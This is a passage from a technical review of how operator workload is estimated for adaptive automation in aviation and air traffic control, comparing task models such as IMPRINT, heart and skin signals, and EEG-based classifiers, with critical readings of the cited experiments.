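Whether 83 per cent is too much depends on the limit used. Roychoudhury and colleagues cite one author who thought that safety begins to decline above 80 per cent of the available time, and expert controllers who put the limit at 90 per cent. Whichever limit is used, the model can apply it to forecast traffic and trigger help before the aircraft arrive, whereas performance shows only how the operator has coped so far.

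The result also depends on the assumed durations. A controller who took 25 per cent longer on every task in the table except the background activities would need about 102 per cent of the hour. The model would still give 83 per cent for that controller unless someone changed the durations.

### The Army study

The US Army Research Laboratory and Micro Analysis & Design originally developed the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), modelling software that estimates how demanding each task is and how much simultaneous tasks interfere with one another. A pair of tasks that both require looking at a display might therefore score higher than a visual task paired with a spoken one.

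Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, connected IMPRINT to the Army's version of the MATB. They modelled all 192 possible combinations of subtask states and gave each a workload score. During the simulation, the software assigns the score for the current combination. It can also display workload over the previous ten seconds and projected workload for the next five. When the score rises above an upper limit, the algorithm selects the subtask whose automation should reduce workload most. When the score falls below a lower limit, it selects a subtask to return to the operator. The model can therefore be used to choose what to automate as well as when, which a single heart-rate reading or overall rating cannot.

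Vogl and colleagues chose a model because they considered it not yet technically feasible to turn raw physiological signals into a usable decision. In their view, the signals are noisy and vary with the person and the situation, and the models that interpret them often fail to generalise to other operators or settings. Using IMPRINT instead let them study how automation should take over and hand back tasks without first solving the measurement problem. They call the resulting system "pseudo-adaptive".

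The five-second projection was also easier than it would be in a real aircraft, because the software could read upcoming events from the file that controlled the simulation. An operational system would have to predict events such as the pilot's next radio call or an equipment failure, and wrong predictions would make its workload forecast wrong.

Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, each completed four ten-minute blocks. In two blocks, a transparent display showed the estimated workload and the switching limits, and gave the aviator some control over how the system made decisions. In the other two, an opaque display showed only the automation switches. Each display appeared once with forced handoffs, in which the system moved tasks without the aviator's approval, and once with voluntary handoffs, in which a switch changed colour to suggest a move and the aviator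 decided. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with target scores of 85 per cent for tracking and 80 per cent for the other subtasks.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and harmed multitasking and system monitoring. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for demanding operations. But the averages in their own report do not support the conclusion about displays:

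| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| System monitoring score | 65 | 67 |
| Anticipating what will happen next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Understanding the current situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| NASA-TLX score | 61 | 61 |

These figures combine the forced and voluntary conditions. Only understanding of the situation was clearly better with the opaque display. Neither the NASA-TLX scores nor the ratings during the task differed significantly between displays. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the performance scores so that higher values meant higher workload, and a mistake in interpreting the reversed scores could explain the contradiction. Until someone resolves it, the study is not good evidence for hiding information from pilots.

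The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Aviators scored 0.84 on understanding the situation with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and their communication scores averaged 69 and 44 respectively. With voluntary handoffs, they also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. The difference in understanding may partly reflect the questions, because one was about which tasks had recently been automated, and aviators who had operated the switches themselves would find that easier to answer. Handoff method had no significant overall effect on workload.

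The experiment also used automation with the same trigger in every condition. It therefore compares ways of presenting and carrying out the model's decisions, but does not show whether those decisions came at the right time or helped the aviators more than a fixed schedule would have.

### What the model cannot see

The forced conditions show how little a model can reveal about differences between operators. The system kept average modelled workload at about 23 on IMPRINT's scale, with a standard deviation of less than 2 between aviators. Their NASA-TLX scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points in the same conditions. Some of that variation reflects how people use rating scales, but some aviators may have found the work much harder than others. The model could not distinguish between these explanations, because it gave the same score to anyone facing the same combination of subtasks.

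A model can also leave out the workload added by the switch itself. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, compared IMPRINT models with measurements from 120 people in three experiments. Workload remained higher for a while after a task changed between manual and automatic control. A model that only adds up current tasks would predict a drop in workload as soon as the automation took over, although the operator might still be working out what had changed. Rowan argues that models should include this added workload.

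Better models could correct for other known effects in the same way. A designer could also enter each controller's average task times instead of using the same values for everyone. But those times may change as the controller tires during a shift, and the forecast traffic contains no information about that change.

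## What do heart rate and skin response reveal, and how quickly?

Unlike the output of a task model, heart and skin signals can differ between two controllers handling the same traffic. Inexpensive sensors can record both signals all day without the operator having to do anything. However, the heart also pumps blood to the muscles and sweat glands cool the body, so a change in either signal may have nothing to do with mental effort.

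### How mental effort reaches the heart and skin

The autonomic nervous system regulates organs that people do not consciously control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, for example by speeding up the heart and making the palms sweat. Its parasympathetic branch slows the heart, mainly through the vagus nerve, and dominates at rest. When a task becomes more demanding, parasympathetic influence usually weakens and sympathetic activity increases, so the heart beats faster.

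Heart rate variability usually falls at the same time. At rest, the heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out, and this rhythm depends largely on the vagus nerve. As the nerve's influence weakens, the time between beats becomes more even.

Shaffer and Ginsberg (2017) report in *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* that the parasympathetic nerves take effect in less than a second and the sympathetic nerves in more than five. They add that when one branch becomes more active, activity in the other can rise, fall or stay the same. The LF/HF ratio, a popular index that compares slow fluctuations in the heartbeat with fast ones, therefore does not always reflect the balance between the branches, although many researchers interpret it that way.

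The sweat glands are simpler than the heart because only the sympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system controls them (Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues, 2025, *Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration*).

### Calculating variability

A common measure of variability is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences between heartbeat intervals. Suppose a sensor records four intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds. The successive differences are 10, −20 and 15. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives:

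RMSSD = √((100 + 400 + 225) / 3) = √241.7 ≈ 15.5 ms

The average interval is 801 milliseconds, which corresponds to a heart rate of about 75 beats a minute.

If the sensor registers the beat between the second and third intervals 50 milliseconds late, the intervals become 800, 860, 740 and 805 milliseconds. The heart rate is still 75 beats per minute, but RMSSD rises to 86 milliseconds. Such an error has less effect in a longer recording, but Shaffer and Ginsberg note that even two errors in five minutes can significantly distort the result.

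### How short can the window be?

A few beats are enough to estimate heart rate roughly. RMSSD needs more beats because it depends on how the intervals between them change over the breathing cycle, and a resting person may take only two or three breaths in ten seconds. The conventional recording lasts five minutes, but researchers have proposed 60, 30 and 10 seconds for RMSSD. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors*, a review of methods, concludes that RMSSD doesn't need more than two minutes and that ten seconds can give a valid value. The LF/HF ratio requires about five minutes, partly because the slow fluctuations it includes can last 25 seconds.

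"Valid" here generally means that a short recording agrees with a longer one, which does not guarantee that it can detect a change in one person's workload. *Assessment of Ultra-Short Heart Variability Indices Derived by Smartphone Accelerometers* makes a more relevant comparison, between rest and mental stress. With 60-second windows, median RMSSD was 39 milliseconds at rest and 23 under stress. It also dropped significantly with ten-second windows, but the resting median was 54, 41 or 57 depending on whether the window came from the beginning, middle or end of the recording. In the beginning window, the middle half of participants' values ranged from 36 to 69 at rest and from 15 to 48 under stress, so a single reading of 40 could come from either condition.

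Longer windows give steadier readings but respond more slowly. Suppose a controller's RMSSD drops immediately from 40 to 20 milliseconds when traffic builds up, and the automation starts when the reading falls below 30. With a five-minute window, the reading would take almost three minutes to cross that limit, because the window would still contain many of the earlier beats. With a one-minute window, it would take about 35 seconds.

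The actual delay may be longer. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which heart rate reflected changes in workload immediately, while heart rate variability measures lagged by up to six minutes. The parasympathetic nerves act too fast to explain such a lag, though long recording windows might account for part of it. Heart rate is more practical than variability for monitoring a controller whose traffic doubles in ten minutes.

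### Fast and slow changes in the skin

Researchers measure skin conductance by passing a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. Sweat makes the skin conduct better. The signal has a tonic component, the general level, which drifts slowly, and a phasic component, made up of brief rises called skin conductance responses. A response typically follows its cause within one to five seconds, according to *Mutual Information between EDA and EEG in Multiple Cognitive Tasks*.

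Skin conductance rises faster than it recovers. *The potential of Virtual Reality as anxiety management tool*, a clinical trial that used skin sensors, explains that conductance falls as the skin reabsorbs sweat and cannot rise further once the sweat ducts are full. If two alarms sound close together, the response to the second may start before the first response has faded, or may hardly show at all. A system that relies only on the conductance level could also keep the automation on after the operator has recovered.

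Counting skin responses avoids some of these problems. People at rest produce one to five a minute without any identifiable cause, and more than 20 when highly aroused, according to *Classification of Drivers' Workload Using Physiological Signals in Conditional Automation*. Ten seconds may be enough to tell those extremes apart. But if a moderate load produces 8 responses a minute and a heavier one 12, a ten-second window would contain on average 1.3 or 2, and the system would have to count for much longer to distinguish them.

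### Which measures follow taskload?

The best evidence for heart rate comes from driving. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* describes experiments, both in simulators and on the road, in which heart rate rose step by step as a spoken side task became harder. In *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026) report a simulator study of 892 drivers in which higher load raised heart rate and lowered RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability. Average heart rate separated the conditions better than the variability measures, which are harder to compute. However, an average difference detected in a sample this large may be too small for judging one driver's workload.

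Results from other tasks are less encouraging. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reports no link between heart rate and the difficulty of the battery, although the LF/HF ratio did increase. The review also notes that heart rate variability distinguishes work from rest better than it distinguishes difficulty levels within the same task. An adaptive system needs to tell difficulty levels apart, since its operator is already working.

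Pereira and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of people working with industrial robots, most with between 10 and 20 participants. Several found no difference in heart rate between conditions, while two found that it changed with mental effort. In two studies, skin conductance rose with the complexity of assembly work. One of these, with 36 participants, found higher skin conductance when people worked without the robot, which suggests a heavier load. But RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, was also higher without the robot, which suggests a lighter load. Alsanousi and Prabhu conclude that skin conductance does not reliably separate workload levels in complex, changing tasks, the kind adaptive automation is for.

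### A memory task compared with emotional pictures

Boffet, Arsac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Cognitive Load Modulation by EDA and HRV*, tested whether heart and skin signals can distinguish mental effort from emotion. Students sat in a quiet room and watched an animal documentary, then viewed a slideshow of 40 pleasant and unpleasant pictures, then did a memory task, each for ten minutes. In the memory task, they saw a series of letters and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. The researchers recorded heart activity with a chest electrocardiogram (ECG) and skin conductance from two fingers.

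| Measure | Documentary | Pictures | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score (median) | 28 | 46 | 71 |
| Self-rated stress, 1 to 100 (median) | 6 | 11 | 19 |
| Phasic skin conductance index (mean) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| RMSSD in milliseconds (mean) | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| Index of fast heartbeat fluctuations (mean) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.24 |

RMSSD did not change in response to the memory task, but a more complex analysis of the same heartbeats showed a small drop in the fast fluctuations. The skin index distinguished the memory task from the pictures much better. If the values were normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the mean values for the two conditions would misclassify about 16 per cent of the skin readings, compared with about a third of the readings for fast fluctuations. These readings are ten-minute averages, and shorter ones would probably vary more.

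It is less clear that the skin index measured mental effort specifically. Boffet and colleagues write that stress did not differ between the pictures and the memory task, but their table marks the difference as significant. The memory task also came last and was the only one that required a response, so time in the session or the key presses may have contributed.

They also propose that people fall into three groups, whose workload shows mainly in the skin, mainly in the heart or in both. This would be important for calibration, because a designer could choose the best sensor for each operator. But the groups contain 102 "individuals" (39, 24 and 39), and the analysis included only 34 people. Since 102 is three times 34, the groups probably consist of recordings from the three conditions, and if so they do not show that people differ in this way.

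### The exosuit comparison

In *Physiological Measures of the Mental Workload in Users*, Mariani, Lambranzi and colleagues (2025) took measurements while people walked rather than sat. In each two-minute trial, 18 healthy participants walked on a treadmill at 3.5 kilometres an hour and either just walked, counted down aloud or subtracted threes aloud. Some trials used a soft robotic suit that assists the hips and ankles. Participants did all three tasks without the suit, with it switched off and with it switched on, in random order, and filled in the NASA-TLX after every trial.

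A wristband recorded their heartbeats, from which the researchers calculated the Baevsky stress index. It rises when the intervals between beats become shorter and more alike:

Stress index = share of intervals in the commonest 50 ms band (%) / (2 × commonest interval × range of intervals)

If half the intervals fall in a band at 0.8 seconds, and the longest interval is 0.3 seconds longer than the shortest, the index is 50 / (2 × 0.8 × 0.3), or about 104. One misplaced beat that increased that difference to 0.4 seconds would lower the index to about 78.

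NASA-TLX scores were significantly higher for both counting tasks than for walking alone, with the suit on or off. The stress index showed no significant differences, and in both suit conditions its average was even lower for subtraction than for simple counting. Mariani and colleagues suggest that the suit was helping people with the harder task, but chance is a simpler explanation because the differences were not significant. Pupil size differed significantly between tasks in only one comparison.

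This result does not rule out an effect of mental arithmetic on the heart. The trials were short, the sample was small and the researchers set a strict threshold because they made 18 comparisons. Both counting tasks also required people to speak while walking, which itself affects the heartbeat. Even the questionnaire scores differed between easy and hard counting only when participants wore the suit switched off. Still, real operators may walk and talk while working, and under these conditions the index would have given an adaptive system no usable signal.

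### Everything else that moves the signals

Heart and skin signals have low diagnosticity because they often cannot show even whether a change has a mental cause. A controller's heart rate may rise because traffic is heavy, because they have just climbed stairs, or because a supervisor has criticised them.

Physical work can easily mask the effect of mental work on heart rate. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes a classification from a study of 28 machine-industry workers, in which 70 to 100 beats a minute counts as low workload and 125 to 150 as high. A seated controller whose heart rate rose from 72 to 90 during a difficult conflict would still be classified as having low workload.

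Speech disrupts breathing and therefore the rhythm of the heart, which is a particular problem in jobs that depend on the radio. Controllers talk more when there are more aircraft, so a system that seems to detect workload might really be detecting speech. It could then fail if typed messages replaced some of the radio calls.

Heat affects the skin signal directly because sweat glands mainly regulate body temperature. Boffet and colleagues kept their room between 20 and 22 degrees and asked participants to avoid caffeine and alcohol for 24 hours. Few control rooms could impose that restriction on a night shift. Correcting for each operator's resting level removes stable differences between people, but not the effect of coffee drunk mid-shift.

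Fatigue may make workload look lower than it is. *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, a meta-analysis, found that mental fatigue raised RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability that higher workload usually lowers. An adaptive system could therefore misjudge a tired controller and might hand work back just as their capacity was shrinking. Practice also affects heart measures. In *Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye*, which used six mental tasks, most heart measures changed from session to session as people gained experience, but very few changed with difficulty.

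Heart rate variability can change before a task begins. In *Heart rate variability reveals graded task difficulty effects and sensitization dynamics*, Jian, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variability shifted with the difficulty of the coming task in 12 students waiting to do mental arithmetic. This could give an adaptive system an early warning, but the system might also react to a difficult period that never arrives.

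### Wearing a sensor through a shift

A wristband avoids chest electrodes and leaves the fingers free. It shines light into the skin and detects the pulse from changes in blood volume. Idesis and colleagues report that this method gives variability traces similar to those from an ECG, but movement and poor contact with the skin can degrade the signal. Mariani and colleagues did not record an ECG alongside their wristband, so they could not tell how much of the null result was due to the sensor rather than the heart.

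Even when the wrist is still, a wristband's sampling rate limits how precisely it can time heartbeats. The wristbands in the exosuit experiment and in Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Signals of Success and Struggle*, sampled the pulse 64 times a second, or once every 15.6 milliseconds. That interval is as large as the RMSSD in the worked example. Software can estimate the position of a beat between samples, but RMSSD is calculated from such small differences that timing errors can distort it much more than they distort heart rate.

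Cao and colleagues tested a wristband in good conditions, recording 35 seated people as they played a card-based video game. They used data from the easier early battles to predict who would win the final one. From heart data in 15-second windows, their model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Adding eye data raised it to 0.86. However, the model predicted success, which is not the same as workload. The researchers also adjusted each reading using the player's average across the recording, which a live system would not yet have.

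Skin conductance is harder to measure at the wrist, because the sweat glands most closely related to behaviour are on the palms and soles. Finger electrodes would interfere with using a keyboard or joystick. Idesis and colleagues describe a study in which one person wore a skin sensor for more than 90 hours of classes, leisure and other daily activities. A model trained on that person's own data scored 63 per cent on a measure of how well it ranked high-effort periods above low-effort ones, where chance is 50 per cent.

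A wristband's motion sensor could show when to discard a reading, but the system would then have gaps whenever the operator moved a lot, possibly including when they most needed help. For a seated operator, heart rate measured over 15 to 30 seconds is probably the most usable of these signals, provided the system also has taskload data. A rise in heart rate that coincides with six more aircraft is better evidence of overload than the same rise when the sector is quiet.

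## How is workload read from EEG while the work goes on?

Heart rate and skin conductance reflect mental effort indirectly, through nerves that also respond to heat, exercise and speech. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity, so researchers have hoped it would follow workload more closely. But the EEG signal is weak, and an adaptive system has to separate it from stronger signals from the eyes and muscles before it can determine whether a reading is high for that operator.

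### Frequency bands

An electrode on the scalp picks up the combined activity of many nerve cells as a voltage that fluctuates by millionths of a volt. Software splits a stretch of this signal into its frequencies and adds up the power, or strength, in each of several bands. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, defined theta as 4 to 8 cycles per second (hertz), alpha as 8 to 13 and beta as 13 to 22. Other researchers extend beta to about 30 hertz.

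When a task becomes more demanding, theta power usually rises at the front of the head and alpha power falls over the parietal region, towards the back. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes an index built on this pattern that correlated strongly with people's own ratings. However, Freeman cites a 1988 study in which theta fell as the task became harder.

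### Signals that do not come from the brain

An artefact is anything in the recording that the brain did not produce. Al-Hudhud, Alqahtani and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices*, distinguish technical artefacts, such as power-line interference, from those that come from the body. Power-line interference has a known frequency, so a filter can remove it. Eye and muscle artefacts are harder to remove because they are much larger than the EEG and overlap with the frequency bands of interest. A blink causes a slow voltage swing that adds to theta, while tense face and neck muscles add to the higher frequencies, including beta.

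Software can discard the stretches of EEG that contain artefacts, which loses data, or estimate the artefacts and subtract them, which may also remove some brain activity. The errors that remain may not be random. Like a system based on heart signals, one based on EEG may partly be detecting how much the controller talks or looks around.

### The engagement index

The best-known EEG index for adaptive automation combines three bands:

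Engagement index = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Suppose beta accounts for 0.20 of the total power, alpha for 0.25 and theta for 0.30. The index is 20 × 0.20 / (0.25 + 0.30), or about 7.3. The factor of 20 only makes the numbers more convenient, and some researchers leave it out. The ratio is based on the idea that beta increases when a person is alert and involved, while alpha and theta increase when attention drifts.

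Engagement in this sense differs from workload. Suppose the task becomes harder and the brain responds in the usual way, with alpha falling from 0.25 to 0.20 and theta rising from 0.30 to 0.35. Their sum is still 0.55, so if beta has not changed, the index stays at 7.3 despite the heavier load. The index is better suited to detecting an operator who has stopped paying attention than one who has too much to do.

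### Choosing an index by closing the loop

In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) compared EEG indices by letting each one control the automation and watching how the whole system behaved, rather than by checking which one differed most between easy and hard tasks. They tested four candidate indices and three others as experimental controls.

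They tested each index under two opposite rules. Under negative feedback, which counteracts the measured change, the computer took over a tracking task when the index rose and returned it to the participant when the index fell. Under positive feedback, which reinforces the change, the participant took manual control when the index rose and the computer took over when it fell.

If an index reflects engagement, and steering is more engaging than watching, the task should switch between manual and automatic control more often under negative feedback than under positive feedback. Under negative feedback, steering raises the index, which turns on the automation, which then lowers the index. Under positive feedback, steering raises the index, which keeps the participant steering. An index unrelated to the task would produce about the same pattern of switching under both rules. By this test, beta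 / (alpha + theta) was the best candidate.

The test is ingenious because it needs no questionnaire or other outside standard of engagement. But it shows only that the index differs between steering and watching. Moving a joystick may also tense muscles whose activity adds to the beta signal, and an index that responded to this would also pass the test.

Pope and colleagues had only six participants, so Freeman repeated the experiment with 36 students, twelve for each of three indices. The students did the tracking task of the MATB while the computer ran the other three. The software calculated the index over 40 seconds and updated it every two seconds. Again, beta / (alpha + theta) produced more switches under negative than under positive feedback. The other two indices, beta / alpha and 1 / alpha, showed no consistent pattern.

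Participants also tracked more accurately under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03. This advantage did not differ significantly between the three indices. Two of them had failed the switching test, so the improvement may not have come from measuring engagement correctly. However, Freeman had performance data for only 18 people, six per index, which may have been too few to detect a real difference between the indices.

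Both experiments relied on whether the index was rising or falling, not on its level. The automation could therefore take over the tracking task from an operator who was barely paying attention, because the index had risen slightly from a very low value. Later versions of the system compared the index with the operator's average from a baseline recording.

### From the scalp to a switch

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a system that learns a separate formula for each operator. They call it a passive brain–computer interface, meaning it uses brain activity the person is not trying to control. They tested it at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, on twelve air traffic control students finishing three years of training.

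Each student wore nine electrodes with conductive gel, six at the front of the head and three over the parietal region. The software first removed frequencies below 1 and above 30 hertz. It then detected blinks at the electrode in the middle of the forehead, where they show up strongly, and subtracted a share of that electrode's signal from each of the others. It had worked out the shares during calibration, and it left stretches without blinks unchanged.

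Next, the software cut the signal into two-second pieces, called epochs, starting a new one every eighth of a second. It rejected any epoch in which the voltage exceeded 100 microvolts in either direction, drifted steadily, or jumped by more than 25 microvolts from one sample to the next. The system needed these checks because the students spoke and moved as controllers normally do.

For the remaining epochs, it calculated frontal theta and parietal alpha power. Aricò and colleagues set the bands individually because the dominant alpha frequency differs between people. In later work, some of the same researchers defined theta as the range from 6 hertz below a person's alpha peak to 2 hertz below it. This gives the usual 4 to 8 hertz for someone whose peak is at 10 hertz, and 3 to 7 hertz for someone whose peak is at 9.

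Calibration consisted of three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. A stepwise classifier then selected the measurements, such as theta power at a particular frequency and electrode, that best separated the two. It started with the most statistically significant measurement and added others one at a time, dropping any that no longer contributed. With enough measurements, a classifier can fit accidental differences between two short recordings, so the researchers stopped adding them once the improvement became small.

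The result is a weighted sum. With invented numbers, a student's formula might be:

Workload output = 0.06 × theta − 0.04 × alpha + 0.30

The output is 0.30 in easy traffic, with theta at 6 and alpha at 9, and 0.58 in hard traffic, with theta at 8 and alpha at 5. In this formula, unlike in the engagement index, a rise in theta and a fall in alpha both raise the output. Another student could have quite different weights.

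The output from single epochs varies too much to control the automation, so the system averaged it over the last 30 seconds. The researchers chose this interval with controllers and human factors experts, as a compromise between following changes in workload and avoiding too much switching. Averaging also causes a delay. If the output in the example jumped from 0.30 to 0.58 and the threshold were 0.48, the average would take about 20 seconds to cross it.

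The researchers set a separate threshold for each student. They divided the calibration data into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. They then picked the threshold that came closest to identifying all the hard epochs without misclassifying any easy ones. The thresholds averaged 0.48. A threshold set this way separates two amounts of traffic, and the boundary between them need not be the point at which a controller becomes overloaded.

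On average, the classifier identified 75 per cent of the calibration data correctly, where guessing would give 50. This figure was calculated before the output was averaged over 30 seconds, which should have made the readings steadier. However, the figure may be too high because the epochs overlap. Three minutes contain only 90 separate two-second epochs, but the overlapping method produces more than 1,400, and neighbouring ones share 94 per cent of their data. If neighbouring epochs were split between the training and test data, the researchers were partly testing the classifier on data used to train it.

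### Twelve student controllers

The students then did two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with the adaptive system and one without. Each began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones, and most analyses excluded the transition between them. When the index exceeded the threshold, the system changed the radar display but did not take over any aircraft. It hid non-critical alerts and irrelevant aircraft, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more conspicuous.

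| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in hard and easy periods | More in hard periods | 0.04 |
| Reaction times with and without the system | Faster with it | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX score with and without the system | Not significantly different | 0.068 |
| EEG index in hard and easy periods, without the system | Higher in hard periods | 0.03 |
| EEG index in hard and easy periods, with the system | Not significantly different | 0.65 |
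| EEG index in hard periods, with and without the system | Lower with it | 0.04 |
| EEG index in easy periods, with and without the system | Not significantly different | 0.95 |

Aricò and colleagues conclude that the system activated at the right times, reduced workload and improved performance. The results support these conclusions, but only weakly. The four significant p-values lie between 0.03 and 0.045, while a strict correction for seven comparisons would require values below about 0.007. Three of the four also depend on the same EEG index, so they are not independent evidence.

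The index is a questionable measure of success because it also controlled the system. Hiding aircraft gives the student less to look at, which may change eye movements and parietal alpha even if the work is no easier. Aricò and colleagues say the questionnaire, which was independent of the index, confirmed the benefit, although the difference was not significant. However, the students gave one rating for the whole 15 minutes, which could have hidden a benefit confined to the hard period.

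Reaction time is the best evidence that the students were helped. The researchers combined the times for seven operations, such as giving an aircraft a new flight level or handing it to the next sector, and adjusted for the number of aircraft each student had accepted. The combined time measures how quickly the students used the interface, but not whether they kept the aircraft safely apart.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not have depended on the EEG. The study compared the clearer display with no help, and the display might have helped just as much if it had appeared at random times or stayed on throughout. A control group with randomly timed help would have tested this. Later experiments on the engagement index used yoked controls, who received another person's schedule of switches.

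The higher number of activations in hard periods is also weak evidence that the EEG was useful. The hard period always came last, so fatigue or a gradual change in the recording could have contributed. A simple rule that changed the display whenever the number of aircraft passed a limit could have produced the same result without electrodes. To be worth using, the EEG would have to identify students who were struggling with few aircraft or comfortable with many, and comparing easy and hard periods cannot show whether it did.

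The researchers had a stake in the method because they had patented the classifier and their affiliations included BrainSigns, a spin-off company of Sapienza University of Rome.

### When the operator has too little to do

Several of the same researchers later applied the method to the opposite problem of keeping controllers vigilant, or alert enough to notice the rare event that needs their attention. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, simulated a future control room in which automation handles nearly all the traffic around Munich airport. When the EEG indicated low vigilance, the system reduced the automation. Controllers then had to issue clearances by hand and answer questions about the traffic, and the display highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for some time.

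A rise in frontal theta could mean that a controller is working hard and needs help, or that the controller is getting drowsy and needs something to do. Di Flumeri and colleagues report that both theta and alpha generally increase as vigilance declines. Alpha usually falls under load, so it helps to tell the two states apart. But a classifier trained only on easy and hard traffic may not detect drowsiness.

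The researchers therefore calibrated this system with a boring task. Fourteen professional Italian controllers watched automated traffic for 15 minutes. They answered questions at the third and fifth minutes and expected more, but none came. The classifier learned to distinguish the first five minutes, which the researchers labelled high vigilance, from the last five, labelled low vigilance. Anything else that changed during the 15 minutes, such as posture or the contact between electrode and skin, could also have influenced the classifier.

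Each controller then did two 45-minute scenarios, one fully automated and one in which the system could change the level of automation every five minutes. The average vigilance score was 0.51 with adaptive automation and 0.42 with full automation, and the EEG indicated low vigilance for 39 per cent of the time compared with 60. Both differences were significant (p = 0.0023 and 0.002), a stronger statistical result than the one from Toulouse. As in that experiment, however, the same index controlled the automation and measured its success. The controllers' ratings of mind-wandering did not differ significantly between the scenarios, nor did their NASA-TLX scores, which averaged 43 with adaptive automation and 38 without.

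Eye tracking gave some independent support, because controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner when the automation was adaptive (p = 0.045). The other eye measure, fixations per second, is less convincing. The researchers had planned to treat a higher rate as a sign of vigilance, but when they found a lower rate with adaptive automation, they interpreted it as more careful looking. They could not measure performance because the controllers did too little to score.

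Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test randomly timed changes, which they expect would have worked less well. That is plausible, but in the engine-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, a fixed schedule worked about as well as a performance trigger. Giving bored controllers some work every so often might produce most of the benefit without EEG.

### Dry electrodes

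Wet electrodes like those in both experiments need gel, which takes time to apply, gradually dries and has to be washed out of the hair. Dry electrodes touch the scalp directly, often through small pins. *The Dry Revolution* compared three types that need no added gel with wet electrodes on twelve men doing easy and hard sums. The classifiers distinguished easy from hard sums about equally well with every type. One type, made of solid gel, worked for almost eight hours after a few minutes' soaking in salt water, which is long enough for most shifts. But the men sat still, and none had hair longer than 8 centimetres.

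The comparison also tested each type in turn, so a participant's state could have changed between recordings. Pan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype Against Wet Electrode EEG*, avoided this problem by recording from dry and wet electrodes at the same time. In 19 seated students at rest, they found no significant difference between the two in the power of any frequency band. They did not test a workload task, and their headset has no parietal electrodes, so it could not provide the alpha measurement that Aricò and colleagues used.

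Dry electrodes are harder to use in real working conditions. Dehais, Duprès and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Pilot's Mental Workload Using ERPs and Spectral Power*, used a system with six dry electrodes to record 22 pilots in real aircraft under low and high load. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* (2025) lists engine vibration, electromagnetic interference and the pilot's own muscles among the difficulties in a cockpit. Caps with 32 or 64 electrodes are too cumbersome to wear for long, but a system with only a few electrodes cannot use independent component analysis, a common cleaning method that separates brain signals from artefacts by comparing many channels.

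Headbands, earbuds and headphones with built-in electrodes are more comfortable still. *ErgoAssist* (2026) describes studies that used such devices to classify mental load, including outside the laboratory. It also notes that dry contacts, movement and uncontrolled surroundings degrade the signals, and that few researchers have studied these three problems together. An operator at work would usually face all three.

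An EEG headband may sit in the right place to measure workload. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (2026) compared groups of electrodes across five datasets, testing the models on people they had not been trained on. Models that used only frontal or nearby electrodes did better than models that used the whole scalp. The forehead is also a practical place for electrodes because it has no hair to get in the way. But the models predicted how people rated their workload, so any weakness in those ratings carries over to the predictions. Frontal electrodes also pick up the most interference from the eyes.

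### Newer models

Many recent studies replace the stepwise classifier with a neural network, which can learn patterns that its designers did not specify. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* lists accuracies of 75 to 86 per cent, mostly from flight simulators. These percentages are not directly comparable. The 75 per cent comes from a model that distinguished four mental states, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Aricò and colleagues reached the same figure with only two states. The four-state result also comes from only seven pilots.

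Two recent models are deliberately small so that they could run during a task. *FOCUS* (2026) uses Mamba-2, a type of network designed to process long sequences efficiently, and *One-Block Transformer (1BT) for EEG-Based Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026) reduces a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to a single block. But computing time was never the main obstacle. The system in Toulouse already ran live in 2016, and most of its delay came from averaging a noisy signal. Both new models were trained on recordings labelled easy or hard. Those labels describe the taskload, so a person who found the hard version easy would still be labelled as having high workload. A more powerful network trained on such labels may only become better at recognising which task the person is doing. A smaller network also still needs to be recalibrated for new people and new days.

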